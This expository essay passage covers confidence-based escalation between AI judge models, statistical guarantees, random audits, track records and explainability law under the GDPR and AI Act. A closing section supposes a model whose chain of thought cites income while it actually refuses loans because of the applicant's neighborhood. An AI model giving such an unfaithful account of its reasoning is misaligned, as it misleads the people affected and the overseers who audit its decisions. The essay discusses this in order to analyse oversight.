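### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold that works on one set of cases can fail on another. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 for escalating from Jev to GPT-5.6, using 96 labeled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the combination was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone. On RewardBench 2, the threshold Subramanian chose for Jev led to no escalations.

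Small samples cause part of the problem. In simulations, Li and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose no more than two points of accuracy. In 40% to 50% of the simulations, that threshold lost more than two points on the pairs not used to choose it. They then tried a more cautious rule, which required a pessimistic estimate of the loss, adjusted for sample size, to stay within two points. With about 100 labeled pairs, this rule reduced the failure rate to about 5%.

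In a live test of the cautious rule on 570 pairs from two new sets, Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time. The combination exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it lost most of the savings because it escalated 74% of the pairs. It cost about three-quarters as much as GPT-6 alone.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Sometimes even the strongest model is not reliable enough to decide a case, and the system should leave it undecided. In selective prediction, a system acts only on the answers a model is most confident of. The share of cases it acts on is its coverage.

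Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, combined selective prediction with escalation and proved a guarantee about the result. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people's judgments. The system tries a cheap model first, then stronger ones, and gives no answer if none of them is confident enough. To set a threshold, the method works through these steps on a few hundred cases that people have already judged:

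1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and find the cases where the model's confidence is at least that high.
2. Count how often the model disagrees with people on those cases, and compute an upper limit for the true disagreement rate that allows for chance.
3. If the limit is no higher than the target allows, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop when the limit exceeds the target, and use the last threshold that passed.

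Suppose the target allows 10% disagreement, and the user accepts a 10% risk that the method will miss it. If the model is confident enough on 100 cases and disagrees with people on 5 of them, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With 6 disagreements the limit is just over 10%, so the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 6%.

Jung and colleagues tested this on people's preferences between chatbot answers, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, as the guarantee requires. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, without the upper limit, met the target in only 54% of them. The system answered 63% of the cases and left the rest unanswered.

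The guarantee applies only if the labeled cases are a random sample of the kind the system will handle, so it would not cover the payroll company's tickets about a new product. Jung and colleagues tested one change in the kind of case by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but all the answers came from the same collection of user conversations, so the change was fairly mild.

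The guarantee also covers agreement with human judgments, which may be wrong. It applies to the accepted cases as a group, so a system could meet a 90% target on support tickets while getting every ticket from one small client wrong.

### Products that choose how long to think

Some developers let users choose the thinking effort. Qwen3 has a setting to turn thinking on or off, and GPT-OSS offers low, medium and high effort. Other products set it automatically, either with a separate router or by letting the model adjust how long it reasons.

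When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, also from 2025, instead had a setting that let the model itself adjust its thinking to the difficulty of the request.

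A router that acts before the model answers has no confidence figure to use, so it must estimate the benefit of reasoning from the request alone. The payroll ticket shows why this is hard, because a short message containing the words "no rush" looks easy. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for using a separate module to make the choice. On navigation problems in a constrained environment, a system with a module that chose between a fast solver and a slow one made better decisions than either solver alone, and used fewer resources. But navigation is a much narrower task than answering whatever a chatbot's users ask.

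The provider may also have a reason to escalate less often than the user would want. Under a flat monthly subscription, for example, the provider pays for the extra computation, while the user bears most of the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Confident errors

Confidence-based escalation never catches errors that the first model makes with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 0.9, Jev was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of the JudgeBench pairs it answered without escalation. On another benchmark, the rate was 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have removed most of those errors but escalated 76% of the pairs.

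*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports a much worse example, a group of 510 answers from a Qwen model that had an average confidence of 92%, though only six were right. These answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, so they were not short direct answers, but a confidence threshold would have the same problem with those.

Escalation can also hide these errors from the people running the system. If the payroll company checks only low-confidence tickets, it never learns how many of the other answers were wrong, just as Hogarth's personnel manager never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Results on the escalated tickets may improve steadily while confident errors increase.

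### Random audits

The remedy is to check a random sample of the answers that the system accepted, regardless of confidence. If a share a of these answers is wrong, the probability that N random checks find no errors is (1 − a)ᴺ. To keep this probability at or below η, the company needs at least:

N = ln η / ln(1 − a)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, η is 0.05. The company then needs 299 checks if 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which uses the same calculation to detect dishonest model providers, notes that the number doesn't depend on the total volume, so the company needs no more checks for ten million tickets than for a hundred thousand.

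The calculation assumes the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 checks instead of 299. The auditor should also rate each ticket before seeing the model's rating, because a plausible answer is easy to agree with.

Finding one error doesn't show how common errors are. If 300 checks find 6 errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%. A random sample may contain very few tickets from a small group, such as customers who write in a particular language, so the company should sample important groups separately. It can then use the audited tickets as new labeled cases for resetting its thresholds.

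### When is a person the better second stage?

A second model helps only if it is right where the first is wrong, but models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three low-priced language models at scoring chatbot replies, essays and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

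Escalating to these models therefore mainly saved money compared with using them for everything. Even with the best possible thresholds, chosen after seeing the results, combinations that started with Jev were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

Some of these errors may come from unwritten standards. On six of the seven sets with graded criteria, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than the human raters did. A person who knows how an organization applies its criteria could correct such errors, but a reasoning model would have to infer the convention from the same written criteria as Jev.

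A person is also the better choice when the answer depends on something outside the model's input. A payroll employee can open the contract or phone the customer. But a reasoning model is probably as accurate as a person at counting the days until a deadline, and much cheaper. Li and colleagues report that when human reviewers checked the JudgeBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 differed, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 and with Jev on one.

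The escalation rule also applies to sending tickets to people. If an employee costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on a ticket, c is $1. The employee then has to be only one percentage point more likely to be right than the model if a wrong rating costs $100, but 20 points more likely if it costs $5. Escalating 30% of a million tickets would take 10,000 hours of work, so a company with that many tickets would probably send most doubtful ones to a reasoning model and only some to people.

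The company also cannot assume that q is high just because the second stage is human. Meehl's clinicians were less accurate than simple formulas, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to the reviewer as they do to any other expert. Li and colleagues list a final human review among the designs they did not test, and Rao and Callison-Burch used only models as the second stage. Neither study therefore shows how much accuracy a human reviewer would add.

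Doubtful cases may also be hard for people. In the chatbot comparisons, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per case. On average, 90.2% of judgments matched the majority view on the cases their system answered, but only 81.5% on those it set aside. For such cases, combining several reviewers' judgments may be a better second stage than relying on one reviewer. Similarly, the average judgment of Goldberg's 29 psychologists was more accurate than that of a typical psychologist in the group.

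## When is a track record enough, and when is an explanation needed?

A company that can't find out why a model gave an answer can still count how often such answers are right. A good track record may be all it needs to let the model sort support tickets. Such a record is harder to establish when the model is used to refuse people loans or jobs, and the people refused may be entitled to reasons however accurate the model is.

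### What a track record must contain

A track record is evidence about new cases only if they resemble the past ones. The payroll company therefore needs new results when its products or mix of tickets change, and when it updates the model or edits the instructions.

The track record should include outcomes where they exist, such as whether the customer's staff got paid on time, because employees' ratings can show only whether the model agrees with people.

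The number of cases limits how low an error rate the record can establish. By the same calculation as for random audits, a model that makes no errors in 300 cases has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its error rate. For n cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n. Even a few errors raise it considerably:

| Errors found | Upper bound, 30 cases | Upper bound, 300 cases | Upper bound, 3,000 cases |
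|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 24% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

If one error in 10,000 would be too many, the company needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

These bounds assume that the cases are independent. If 300 tickets all came in during one outage, they are closer to a single case, because a model that gets one right will probably get them all right. The company should also choose its instructions first and then measure their accuracy on tickets it hasn't used. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each on 300 fresh tickets, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score.

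### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Collecting more cases doesn't fix this, because the outcome of each new refusal is also missing.

Suppose a lender approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of them defaulted, a rate of 5%. It now considers a model that would also have approved 6,000. Of these, 5,000 got loans from the lender, and 200 of them defaulted. The lender turned down the other 1,000. The model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.3%, if none of those 1,000 would have defaulted, to 20%, if all of them would have. It is lower than the lender's only if fewer than 100 of them would have defaulted, and the lender's records don't show how many would have.

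The 1,000 might have repaid less often than approved applicants with similar files, because a loan officer may have refused them for something that isn't in the files, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

Judges' bail decisions leave the same gap, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case there, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until its release rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm with the stricter judges using only defendants who had been released, so they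 knew who had come back to court.

The algorithm chose better than the judges. In a simulation of a full policy, it reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The simulation is weaker evidence than the comparison between judges because it depends on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

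Most companies don't randomly assign cases to lenient and strict decision-makers. A lender can create similar evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses in exchange for the information. It is harder to defend releasing defendants at random, or giving dangerous jobs to applicants who seem unqualified.

### Can accuracy outrank explanation?

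Doctors often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue against requiring that medical AI systems be able to justify their recommendations. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy. Explanations can also mislead, as did the theory doctors once used to justify bloodletting.

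London's argument sets a high standard for the evidence. Researchers establish that a drug works mainly through randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets it, so the results don't have the lender's gap. Few published tests of decision models come close to this standard. A drug also stays the same after the trial, whereas providers can update their models at any time. London would limit medical AI systems to the tasks on which someone has verified their accuracy.

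Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2018), give this position a more general basis. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing how vision works. Durán and Formanek extend this to computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow, and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

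- tests that the program does the calculations it should and that its results match the world
- checks that the results hold up when the assumptions change
- the history of earlier successes and failures with similar methods
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use it

A track record is only part of this list. A customer of a commercial decision model can do some of the testing but has little access to the developers' knowledge of its training.

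A long-standing objection to reliabilism is that any judgment can be described as the result of many different processes. Jev's verdict on a payroll ticket is a case of "Jev answering questions", of "Jev rating tickets" and of "Jev rating tickets with these instructions", and each may have a different error rate. The most specific description is the most relevant, but it usually covers the fewest past cases. Reliabilism doesn't specify which description to use, so someone still has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count.

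### The case for models people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using models that people can understand directly. Rudin objects to the common practice of keeping a black box and fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

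Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consists of meaningful variables. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. On data from Florida, a one-sentence rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it uses age and sex, which many people would object to.

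The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal as a burden of proof. For a decision that deeply affects someone's life, an organization could use a black box only if it could prove that no readable model was similarly accurate. According to the review, this would probably rule out black boxes in nearly all such decisions.

A case from medicine shows what reading a model can add to a track record. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. A readable system trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction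 to send such patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers expected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others they hadn't noticed, so they decided against using it on patients.

Testing the network on more of the hospitals' records would only have confirmed the pattern. Adding asthma to the records of otherwise identical patients would have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to test asthma. With a readable model, people can see patterns they weren't looking for. This is the best argument for Rudin's position where outcomes depend on how people were treated. The payroll company's outcomes also depend on this. A ticket that someone rates 5 gets quick attention, so the customer may suffer no harm, and a model trained on harm might learn that such tickets aren't urgent.

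Her proposal is harder to apply to ordinary language, because no short list of rules about words can reliably identify a customer who is about to miss a deadline. A compromise is to have a model answer a few factual questions, such as whether the customer can still log in, and then apply a written rule to the answers to reach a decision. The model's answers remain unexplained, but a person can check each one against the message. The decision still depends on those answers being accurate, so they need their own track record.

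*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction is reasonable if the doctor can catch the model's errors. But a doctor who sees only a number may not be able to tell when to overrule it, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. What matters to patients is how accurate the doctor and the model are together, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

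### What a bare number can hide

The same debate came up within a week of Jev's release, when Willison objected that its probabilities could hide biases. His example of ranking job applicants is especially difficult because the employer, like the lender, doesn't find out how the people it rejects would have done.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide a serious bias. Suppose a model screens 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from one minority group. If it misjudges 20% of that group and 2% of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 2.9%.

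Willison concludes that structured experiments matter even more for decision models than for ordinary language models, and notes that Jev is cheap enough to run thousands of them. An employer could take 1,000 résumés, change only the name on each so that it suggests a different ethnic group, and compare the scores. At 1,000 tokens per résumé, scoring both versions would take two million tokens and cost about eight cents.

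This experiment can detect a model that reacts to names, but not one that marks people down for their neighborhood, school or employment gaps, any of which may be more common in one group. The employer can vary those too, but then has to decide which of them are legitimate reasons to prefer an applicant, and no experiment can settle that. Willison expects such biases to be hard to untangle.

Reasons would help the employer find such errors, but so can experiments, audits and outcomes, and the best method is whichever finds the most errors for the money. But learning that a model is right about 99% of applicants doesn't help an applicant it has wrongly rejected. They need to know what counted against them to show that they are in the other 1%.

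### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Examples in its recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. Organizations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

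These rules may still apply to a company that sells only a score and leaves the decision to its customer. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a probability from a decision model.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what the information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

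The court found that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

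The ruling also suggests a form of explanation that is possible even with a decision model. A national court may find it enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. A lender could rerun the model with a higher income or fewer late payments and report which changes would have led to approval. This requires no written reasoning, but the lender would have to test enough changes to avoid misleading the applicant.

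The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, it differs from the GDPR right as follows:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems, with such effects, which the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights |
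| Does it apply if a human makes the final decision? | Generally not | Yes |
| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A payroll company's ticket ratings would almost certainly not qualify. According to a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) also says it must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, expects the right to have limited practical impact, partly because it applies only where EU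 law doesn't already provide an equivalent one.

Article 86 formally applies from August 2, 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2, 2027. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment postponing the rules for classifying high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit, to the later date. The amended act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Taken literally, this would leave nobody able to use Article 86 until December 2027, and would exempt many older systems after that.

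The GDPR may change too. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), amendments proposed by the European Commission would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited in all but limited cases. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiations on the final text were still to come. The existing rules apply until those negotiations finish.

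### Could an unfaithful chain of thought serve either purpose?

A chain of thought can help people find errors even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. If the payroll model writes that the bank is open on Sunday, a reader can spot the mistake without knowing what else affected the rating. The chain may also suggest what to vary in an experiment. But because it may be incomplete, a reader who finds no errors in it still can't rule out problems.

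An unfaithful chain of thought could be worse for the person affected than none. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's neighborhood, but its chain of thought cites their income. The applicant may spend weeks gathering payslips to contest a reason that made no difference. The explanation the Austrian woman received also didn't match the assessment that had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice held that the firm had to explain how it reached the result it had actually used. The case didn't involve a language model, but a chain of thought that misstates the basis of a decision would seem not to meet that requirement.

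One could reply that the law accepts something similar from people. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments would suggest that a judge's written reasons may not reflect what swayed the judge, but an appeal court can still check whether those reasons are true and sufficient. London's essay quotes a definition that fits this reply, in which a justification shows that a system's actions are reasonable by the principles of the field. An unfaithful chain of reasoning can meet that standard. If an applicant's income is too low under the lender's published rules, the refusal is justified even if the model based it on something else.

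Stated reasons for refusing a loan are useful only if someone checks them independently and the lender applies them equally. A model could cite low income when it refuses applicants from one neighborhood and overlook the same income elsewhere. Each refusal would look justified on its own, and only comparing many decisions would reveal the discrimination. The lender can prevent this by using the model only to extract income and debts from the application, letting the applicant correct them, and approving or refusing the loan by a published rule. The explanation would then be accurate because the rule made the decision, even if the model's own reasoning remained unknown.
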